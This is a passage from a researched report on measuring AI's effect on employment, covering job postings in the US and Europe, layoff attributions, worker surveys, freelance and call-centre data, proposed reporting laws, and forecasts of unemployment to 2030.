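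European data show a similar pattern within sectors. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, use vacancies registered with France's public employment service. According to IT-Online, they found that by the third quarter of 2026, a 10-point increase in AI exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in French vacancies since ChatGPT's release. The figures were 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden. The relationship first appeared in France in late 2023. That timing fits an AI effect better than the timing of the earlier American decline does, but the researchers say they cannot isolate AI's contribution.

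Canada is an exception. Statistics Canada found that, up to the third quarter of 2025, vacancies in the occupations where AI seemed most likely to replace workers fell at a similar rate to vacancies in other occupations.

In the United States, job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI have recently begun to recover. Indeed Hiring Lab found that these occupations lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but also recovered the most in the final year. Software postings rose almost 15 percent between February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell 7 percent.

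Indeed's series covers only jobs posted on its own site. The index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* measures the change in seasonally adjusted postings since February 2020, which is set at 100. The software index rose from about 63 in February 2025 to about 72.5 in June 2026, recovering only a quarter of its earlier fall from 100.

The reversal is evidence that AI is not steadily replacing programmers, since postings rose just as programming agents became widely available. The reversal may not extend to Europe's largest economies, because software's share of postings did not rise in France or Germany.

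### Junior and senior openings

If AI mainly replaces beginners, junior postings should fall faster than senior ones. The New York Fed found no such pattern within highly exposed occupations. In France, the shortfall in vacancies was 14 percent for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16 percent for those requiring more than four years, not a statistically significant difference.

These results are compatible with the larger fall in young workers' employment in the ADP data. The youngest group loses members faster than older groups, so an equal cut in hiring at every level shrinks it sooner and can reduce its employment the most.

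Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent (the two groups overlap). Young programmers may therefore have gained little from the recovery.

### Errors that imitate displacement

The number of job postings can fall without any loss of jobs. During a hiring boom, employers may leave up postings for jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Removing them later reduces the number of postings but not the number of people hired. Employers who receive too many AI-written applications might also stop advertising and ask their staff for recommendations instead.

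Changes in which jobs employers advertise online can also make hiring in AI-exposed occupations look weaker than it is. Dodini and Smith note that Lightcast's data include too few openings in farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services, where exposure to AI is generally low. If more plumbing firms started advertising online, postings in less exposed occupations would rise, and demand for accountants and programmers would appear to fall behind even if employers hired as many of them as before.

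### Errors that hide displacement

One posting can also fill many jobs. A large accounting firm that recruits 20 trainees through a single posting could cut the intake to 10 without changing the number of postings. The small accounting firm's cancelled traineeship wouldn't show up in that number either if the partners had planned to offer it to someone they knew.

Ordinary chatbot use doesn't appear in job postings, so many firms that use AI end up in the comparison group. If 18 percent of the firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample used AI but their method identified only 3.7 percent, about 15 percent of the supposed non-adopters would be adopters. If AI had the same effect at those firms as at the identified adopters, the true fall in junior employment would be nearly 11 percent instead of the estimated 9.

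AI can also increase the number of postings by making them easier to write. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton let randomly chosen employers on an online labour market start from an AI-written draft. These employers spent 44 percent less time writing and were 19 percent more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires than employers who weren't offered a draft. The additional postings came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

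*More, but Worse*, an earlier draft by Wiles and Horton (2024), reports that employers offered AI help were 20 percent more likely to post a job, but those who posted were 18 percent less likely to hire. The two effects nearly cancel out. If 100 employers would have posted jobs without AI and 50 of them would have hired, 120 would post with AI and about 49 would hire.

If postings rose by 19 percent everywhere for this reason, a 10 percent fall in hiring would look like a 7 percent rise in postings. The effect is probably smaller at ordinary companies, where a manager usually needs a budget and approval before advertising. But it could hide more displacement in office occupations than in any others, because employers are especially likely to write those postings with AI.

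Comparing job openings with hires can help show when postings overstate demand for workers. In October 2026 the US job openings rate reached 4.6 percent, its highest level since May 2024, with finance and professional services leading the increase. The hiring rate held steady, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Hires normally lag openings, so one month's figures cannot show whether employers intend to fill these jobs. If openings stay high for several months and hiring still does not rise, the recovery in postings will be poor evidence that demand for office workers has returned.

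## Layoff counts, and work that employee records leave out

The most direct way to measure displacement is to ask employers or workers which jobs AI eliminated. Three American attempts have produced very different results. Employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Employers who filed layoff notices in New York over about a year attributed none of their layoffs to AI. In a national survey, about 3 percent of workers, equivalent to nearly 5 million people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023.

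### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a company that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 cuts for January to November 2026, down 41 percent from the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 21 percent of these cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). A year earlier, they blamed it for 54,694 cuts, or about 5 percent.

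AI's share of job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Cuts attributed to AI increased by 160 percent, while cuts for all other reasons halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000, as government layoffs dropped by 92 percent. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 11 percent.

The monthly figures also vary widely. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's data, gives 20,992 AI-related job cuts for November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's effect on jobs can't have grown that much in a month, so a few large companies probably announced their plans at about the same time.

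The employer decides whether to name AI as the cause of a layoff, and has reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people. Companies that sell AI can present their own cuts as proof that their products work. But some employers will call a similar cut a restructuring to avoid alarming staff or customers.

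In November, the employers that cited AI as a reason for layoffs included insurers and makers of consumer products. Their explanation is somewhat more believable because they have less to gain from promoting AI than software companies do. But they cited "AI and automation" together, and automation in a factory or warehouse may have nothing to do with chatbots.

Even taken at face value, the 142,393 cuts equal less than one job in 1,000 in the United States. From 2023 to 2025, employers attributed about 72,000 cuts to AI, equal to about 1 percent of the 7.4 million workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced in those years. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts planned rather than completed layoffs and misses employers that don't announce cuts.

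### New York's layoff notices

In March 2025 New York's labour department began asking employers to tick a box on the form they must file before a mass layoff if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers who tick the box must name the technology. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the employers had ticked the box, and National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that this was still true in May.

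Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 162 employers ticked the box. AI accounted for about 5 percent of the job cuts announced nationally in 2025. If each employer had a 5 percent chance of having cut jobs because of AI and saying so, about eight would be expected to tick the box, and the probability of none doing so would be about 1 in 4,000. The question also covers every kind of automation, so even an employer that had installed ordinary warehouse machinery could have answered yes.

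Employers have little reason to tick the box, because doing so brings no reward and could attract attention from unions, reporters or lawmakers. An announcement to investors, by contrast, may raise the share price. National Law Review points out that the state did not amend the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They must also decide for themselves what counts as automation, and whether to tick the box if it was only one of several causes. A blank box is therefore very weak evidence that AI played no part.

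Many layoffs don't require a notice. According to SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, the New York rules apply to employers with at least 50 full-time employees. These employers must file a notice if they lay off 25 or more full-time employees who make up at least a third of the staff at one site, or 250 in total. An employer with 600 people at a single site could lay off 190 of them without filing.

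### Workers who say AI took their job

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Dixon reports in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) that about 3 percent said they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, 95 percent said they had not, and the rest were unsure. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

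The 3 percent is very high compared with other data, though Dixon describes it as surprisingly low. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), an anonymous blog post, calculates that 3 percent represents 4.9 million people, with a sampling range of 3.4 to 6.5 million. Extending the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of displaced workers to the summer of 2026 at the same rate gives roughly 9 million, so if the 4.9 million figure is right, AI would have caused more than half of all displacement.

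A small error rate could produce most of the 3 percent. Suppose 0.5 percent of workers really lost a job to AI, and 2.5 percent of the others say yes because they misread the question or guess wrong about why they were dismissed. The survey would show about 3 percent, and five out of six yes answers would be wrong. The same problem affects the questions about new jobs and promotions.

When workers report why they lost a job, they judge whether AI was the cause, usually without seeing how the employer decided. Blaming AI may be less painful than blaming their own performance. Workers may also have lost a job to AI but accepted the employer's explanation that the company was restructuring.

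The answer depends heavily on whether workers report what their employer told them or what they suspect. SmarterArticles describes a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which 1 percent of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. In a commercial poll of 1,000 laid-off workers that July, 53 percent believed AI or automation had contributed, but 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it. Some of the difference between the surveys arises because Gallup asked for the main reason and the commercial poll asked about any contribution. The commercial poll also relied on volunteers from an online panel, as Dixon's survey did.

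Dixon's survey could also miss real losses, because it covered only people who had a job at the time. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, or about 7 million people. If a tenth of them had lost their last job because of AI, the survey would have missed those 700,000 people.

### The person nobody hired

The accounting firm's cancelled traineeship would not appear in any of these counts. The partners didn't announce a job cut, and a firm with twelve employees doesn't have to file a layoff notice. The graduate who would have been hired probably never knew about the plan. If that graduate now works in a shop, the truthful answer to Dixon's question is no.

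Large employers can also shrink this way. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld. If 7 percent of an employer's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 25 percent fewer people after four years without dismissing anyone. Challenger's total can include thousands of jobs from such a plan, but only if the employer announces it.

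This gap is serious because the payroll and job-posting studies find that employers have reduced employment mainly by hiring less. Layoff counts would remain low even if AI caused all of that reduction.

### Freelancers

Most employment data also omit freelancers and contractors. ADP's payroll panel covers full-time employees, and the wage records that employers file with the states generally leave out independent contractors. Household surveys include self-employed people, but a translator who loses two of five clients still counts as employed.

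If AI replaces paid work, freelancers are likely to be among the first affected, because a client can stop sending work to a freelance copywriter without dismissing anyone or paying severance. Online platforms record each job separately, so a change in demand can show up in their data within weeks.

Early evidence came from the freelance platform Upwork. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers in occupations such as writing and editing with freelancers in occupations less affected by generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, the more affected group's monthly jobs fell by about 2 percent and its earnings by about 5 percent relative to the other group, and strong track records did not protect freelancers from these declines.

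Later studies found larger declines in the number of jobs on offer. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to postings for work that depends more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, postings for image work fell 17 percent. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for skills such as writing and translation was 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend. Jobs lasting one to three weeks declined most, while demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

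These declines are much better evidence of displacement than a general fall in white-collar hiring, because they appeared soon after the tools did and in the kinds of work the tools can do. Clients can stop ordering product descriptions without reorganising, so such a fast decline is more plausible here than at a large employer. Wiles and Horton found that AI-written job advertisements increase the number of postings, so they can't explain the fall.

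A fall in postings may still exaggerate the loss of work. Many posted jobs never lead to a hire, and some clients may have moved to freelancers they already knew. That could help explain why Upwork freelancers' earnings fell by far less than postings did in the later studies. The data in all three studies end in 2023, before AI agents could complete longer projects. The studies show that AI can replace some freelance work quickly, but not how much it had replaced by 2026.

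### Call centres abroad

American employment data also miss the work that American companies buy from other countries. If an airline replaces a contractor in Manila with an AI system that answers calls, nobody leaves an American payroll. Call centres are a useful test because much of their work is routine conversation that AI can now handle, and companies often outsource it.

Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, estimates that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing is consistent with displacement, but self-service websites and apps could also have reduced the number of calls.

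Employers could produce a decline of this size without mass layoffs. If a third of call centre workers leave each year, not filling roughly one vacancy in 17 would be enough. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, so their loss would appear in wage data rather than unemployment data.

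Job growth in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, seems to contradict the global figure. The country's industry association says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* The association has an interest in reporting growth, and it counts a wider range of work than Revelio Labs does, since business process firms also handle tasks such as bookkeeping.

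Both figures could be right. Suppose the Philippines has 10 percent of the world's call centre workers and that workforce grows by 3 percent. A global fall of 5.3 percent would then mean a fall of about 6 percent across the rest of the world. Companies in rich countries may be moving their remaining calls to cheaper locations while AI handles the simplest ones. In that case, some of the jobs lost in rich countries went to people abroad rather than to AI, and the Philippine industry may be growing more slowly than it would have without AI. Headcounts alone can't separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring.

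### Proposals for better data

Several American governments want employers to report AI-related job losses. Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026, according to Giella. California will do the same from July 2027 and publish a quarterly summary. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the size thresholds for notices, so layoffs below them will still go uncounted.

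New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the bill still awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in early September. Annual reports on hiring could reveal some of the vacancies that layoff notices miss.

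The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed it by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

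All these measures would still rely on employers to judge the cause. Penalties for leaving the question blank would help, but heavy duties for employers who answer yes could make reporting worse. National Law Review describes another New York proposal that would give workers whom AI displaces 90 days of continued employment, pay or retraining. An employer could avoid that cost by blaming a reorganisation. Employers would find it harder to evade factual questions, such as how many departing employees they did not replace and which of those employees' tasks software now performs, though answering would take longer than ticking a box.

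Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) argue in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that the EU should require AI companies to give researchers access to their usage data. They reason that firms and workers can only report their own use, and that AI companies benefit when people think the technology's spread is inevitable. Usage logs contain no staffing records, so researchers would also need to match business accounts to payroll data, which would require strict protection for customers' identities and trade secrets.

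Goodger and Wierzbicka also describe a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, officials and campaigners ranked the indicators that Europe should monitor. They gave priority to four:

- Junior job vacancies would give an early warning, but they also fall when interest rates rise or employers recruit without advertising.
- AI exposure and adoption by occupation would show where to look for effects, but not whether anyone had lost work.
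- Changes in firms' structure, such as fewer junior staff per manager, could reveal missing hires. Somebody would still have to establish that AI caused them.
- The labour share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, would reflect lost pay without anyone having to name the cause.

The labour share of GDP responds to too many things to identify a small effect of AI. American workers say AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of GDP, and employers cut paid hours by the full 2.2 percent while output and hourly pay stay the same. The labour share would fall to 58.7 percent. A change in energy prices or company profits could move it by as much.

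## What a small measured effect says about the future

Forecasts of AI's effect on the American labour market by 2030 range from almost nothing to unemployment of 10 percent or more. The studies that find little job loss mostly cover 2023 to 2025, when AI tools were weaker and fewer people used them. Their results are compatible with nearly all of these forecasts, because even the most alarming ones don't require large losses before 2026.

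### What forecasters expect, and why

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In January 2026 he argued that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" that will replace lower-skilled work first, then more skilled work. If so, people who lose one kind of job will have fewer others to move to.

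*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's position has shifted since then. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Customers would then have to buy about ten times as much to keep employment from falling. In June he returned to the warning, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In an essay that month, he announced that Anthropic would put substantial money behind a policy framework for job displacement.

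*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported in late November that Amodei thinks AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If he is now counting from 2026, the end of his forecast period has moved from 2030 to 2031.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET, and that complex work still needs people to direct AI and catch its errors. McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's original window runs until May 2030, so they could both be right, although Lichtenberg presents McCrory's view as a rebuttal of Amodei.

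McCrory's team has also published three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI has little effect on unemployment in the mildest scenario. In the middle one, AI is used for 12 percent of tasks and unemployment reaches 4.6 percent. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, mostly in place of people, and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, which is still close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model leaves out business cycles and policy responses.

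The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. He estimates that it will raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work. For example, a 15 percent saving on 4.4 percent of the work gives 0.66 percent. His estimate is small because he thinks that most tasks exposed to AI are of low value, or that AI can't yet do them reliably. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still describes his view as the most sceptical in the field.

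Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent for the whole decade now looks low. American workers report that AI saves 2.2 percent of their hours. If only half of that is real and labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, the saving is already 0.6 times 1.1, or 0.66 percent. He could still be right if less than half of the reported saving is real, or if workers spend the saved time on things of little value.

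A small productivity gain also doesn't guarantee small job losses. Software that does a clerk's work for slightly less than the clerk's wage eliminates a job but barely raises productivity. Acemoglu himself thinks workers' share of national income will probably fall.

The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years, which Yotzov and colleagues translate into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. The expected fall is 1.2 percent in the United States and 1.4 percent in Britain, where executives expected only 0.8 percent in early 2025. If none of the affected Americans found other work, US unemployment would rise from about 4 percent to just over 5 percent. Executives who expect cuts say about two-thirds will come from hiring fewer people.

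The executives could report only on their own firms, so their answers leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and jobs created when higher productivity raises incomes. American employees are more optimistic and expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over the same period.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, a moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

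The median economist expects unemployment of about 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. The share of adults working or looking for work would be 61.5 percent in the slow scenario and 59.3 percent in the rapid one. With about 270 million American adults, the difference is roughly 6 million people. In the rapid scenario, the share would fall to 55 percent by 2050, though the economists are very uncertain about that figure. Their most common reason for expecting modest effects is that businesses take a long time to put new technology to use.

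Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Those who did disagreed less about how quickly AI will improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Studies of today's labour market address the second question, but only for the AI that firms were using when the studies were done.

### How much an early null result should change a forecast

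Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance of fast displacement, in which AI pushes unemployment above 10 percent by 2030, and a 70 percent chance of slow displacement. An early study then finds no effect on jobs.

The study would very probably have found nothing if displacement is slow, say with a 95 percent chance. But it might well have found nothing even if displacement is fast, because the data end early and headcounts respond slowly to reduced hiring. If that chance is 80 percent, the new belief in fast displacement is:

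*(30% × 80%) ÷ (30% × 80% + 70% × 95%) = 24 ÷ 90.5 = about 27%*

The null result lowers the belief by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Five such studies would lower it to 15 percent if their errors were independent. Their errors are usually correlated, because many studies use the same household survey or exposure scores. If all five would miss displacement for the same reason, the last four add no information and the belief stays at 27 percent.

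The table applies the same rule to other observations, each time starting from 30 percent. The probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Chance if displacement is fast | Chance if it is slow | New belief in fast displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early study finds no job loss | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| An early study finds clear job loss | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| Young workers fall behind in exposed jobs | 60% | 40% | 39% |
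| By the end of 2028, unemployment in exposed jobs has not risen relative to other jobs | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The shortfall among young workers in the ADP data is weaker evidence than a clear job loss would be, because a weak job market for graduates could cause it even if displacement is slow. It would be stronger evidence if it spread to workers in their thirties or persisted after graduate hiring recovered in less exposed jobs.

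Unemployment in exposed occupations becomes a better test of the two views over time, because fast displacement would show up in the data before 2030. McCrory found in a July 2026 update that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, relative to other workers. The same result in 2028 would be much stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast.

The time AI saves could give an earlier warning. For unemployment to rise from 4.1 to 10 percent, about 6 percent of jobs would have to disappear without replacement. Workers now report saving 2.2 percent of all hours, so even if employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, unemployment would not reach 10 percent. The saving grew by about 35 percent a year between late 2024 and spring 2026. If that growth continued, the saving would pass 6 percent in late 2029, within Amodei's original window.

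But almost all of that growth came from new users, and the number of workers who have yet to start is limited. The average weekly user saves about 5.6 percent of their work hours, so even if every American worker used AI and saved that much, the total would be below 6 percent. Fast displacement therefore requires each user to save much more time, or software agents to do work without any employee using them. A sharp rise in savings per user would be a better sign of fast displacement than a further rise in the number of users. Tracking the effect of agents would require data on staffing at the firms that run them.

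### From adopting firms to the whole economy

A forecast of national employment has to combine what happens at firms that adopt AI with what happens elsewhere:

*national effect = adopters' share of employment × their change relative to trend, compared with non-adopters + effect on non-adopters*

The last term is the missing intercept, the effect common to adopters and non-adopters. Comparing the two groups cancels it out, so a forecast for the whole workforce has to add it back.

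In Denmark, AI use rose from 15 percent of surveyed firms in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. The 11 percent employment shortfall among the 2023 adopters may not apply to firms that adopted later, and 43 percent is a share of firms, not of workers. Multiplying the two figures is therefore not a reliable way to predict that Danish employment will fall by 4.7 percent once the newer adopters have had time to adjust.

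Bonin and colleagues find a shortfall, of about 15 percent, only at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. The table uses an invented economy in which small adopters employ 10 percent of workers, large adopters 50 percent and non-adopters the other 40 percent.

| Assumption | Gap at small adopters | Gap at large adopters | Effect on non-adopters | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
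| Every adopter matches the Danish average | −11% | −11% | 0 | −6.6% |
| Only small adopters fall behind | −15% | 0 | 0 | −1.5% |
| Other firms hire the people they would have hired | −15% | 0 | +1.5% | 0 |
| Better tools affect firms of every size | −30% | −10% | −1% | −9% |

The first row overstates the loss if large firms stay on trend, as they have so far, or if the people adopters didn't hire found work elsewhere, as Signe Krogstrup of the Danish central bank thinks they did. Later adopters may also differ from early ones. A firm that bought its first chatbot subscription in 2025 because its competitors had one may use it less than a firm that sought out AI in 2023.

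But later adopters also start with better tools. In March 2025, AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time. Public models now do the same with tasks of up to 27 hours, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). These are mostly software tasks, and the result already exceeds the software benchmark in Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for 2030, although that scenario also covers other abilities and requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. The economists' 39 percent for slow progress therefore looks too high.

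AI's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into fewer jobs. Someone still has to check the work of a system that fails half the time, and the time workers report saving per hour of AI use did not rise between late 2024 and spring 2026. The Danish estimates are too recent to dismiss, but they cover firms that adopted much weaker AI than the agents firms are buying now, so they are a poor basis for predicting those agents' effect.

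### The computer era and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists took about 13 years to reach a consensus on how computers affected productivity, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). By then the effect was substantial. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the late 1990s.

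The productivity J-curve, in which gains follow a costly period of reorganisation, may explain the delay. Productivity looks weak during that period partly because the statistics count the wages paid for reorganising as a cost but don't count the improved way of working as output.

The same process could delay job losses. Suppose AI lets a firm of 100 people do its usual work with 94, but training, checking and connecting systems take up the time of five more. At first the firm needs 99 people, so the job loss is almost invisible. If the extra work ends after three years and sales haven't grown, it will need only 94.

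The Danish workplaces that Humlum and Vestergaard studied may be in the early part of such a curve, and some evidence suggests that early American adopters are too. Highfill and Samuels find in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that industries' uses of AI are associated with more intensive research and development, so firms may have been preparing changes that had not yet affected their results.

The argument has several weaknesses as a forecast. Nearly any null result fits the early part of a J-curve, even if the technology will never have much effect. People also tend to compare AI with technologies that eventually succeeded. Testing the argument would require specifying when productivity should rise and how much firms are investing in the meantime. Most American adopters don't appear to be investing much, since 64 percent told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing about their business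 to use AI.

A later rise in productivity would not necessarily bring job losses, either. By 2000, after the computer-driven boom, computers had eliminated many clerical jobs, but employment had grown elsewhere and American unemployment was only about 4 percent. Amodei would reply that AI can also do the new jobs, so the history of computers is a better guide to how long effects may take than to how many people will have work.

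The timing may also differ from that of earlier technologies. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 50 percent in 1997, and Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to provide 78 percent of capacity. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, 45 percent of American workers were using generative AI. Offices need little new equipment to use it, but reorganising a company may take as long as it did in the 1990s.

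### How well firms predicted their own use of AI

The BTOS asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so researchers can check the answers against what happened. On average, firms' expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Accuracy varied greatly between industries.

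Two points is a large error when adoption changes by only a few points in six months. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) reports that 5.4 percent of firms used AI in early 2024, and that firms' answers about their future use implied a rate of about 6.6 percent by that autumn. Allen's growth figures imply that the actual rate in September 2024 was about 5.7 percent. Adoption rose by about 0.3 points instead of the expected 1.2, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

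Firms' expectations have predicted adoption much better since then. The share of firms planning to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend for about six months before accelerating. Around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and actual use had reached that level by the end of June.

After the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, about 17 percent of firms reported using AI, and just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months. TechInformed reports that just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change would have been about 4 points too low. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how quickly AI would spread in their industries. In Census Bureau surveys up to May 2026, between 20 and 23 percent of all firms expected to use AI within six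 months, but the share using it had reached 25 percent by the start of November.

These plans are therefore a reasonable guide to how many firms will use AI half a year ahead, though the record is short and was interrupted when the question changed. We can learn little about jobs from them. Highfill and Samuels also looked at why firms adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. In industries where more adopters wanted to automate workers' tasks, labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries. The industry data are coarse, so some firms may have replaced workers without affecting the result.

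Firms' expectations about staffing have been less accurate than their expectations about adoption. In the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in early 2024, about 5 percent of firms using AI said it had changed their headcount, and nearly 12 percent expected it to do so soon. Two years later, the share reporting a change over the previous six months was 4.3 percent. More recently, nearly half of the firms in a May 2026 survey by the St. Louis Fed expected no noticeable effect on staffing over the following year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*
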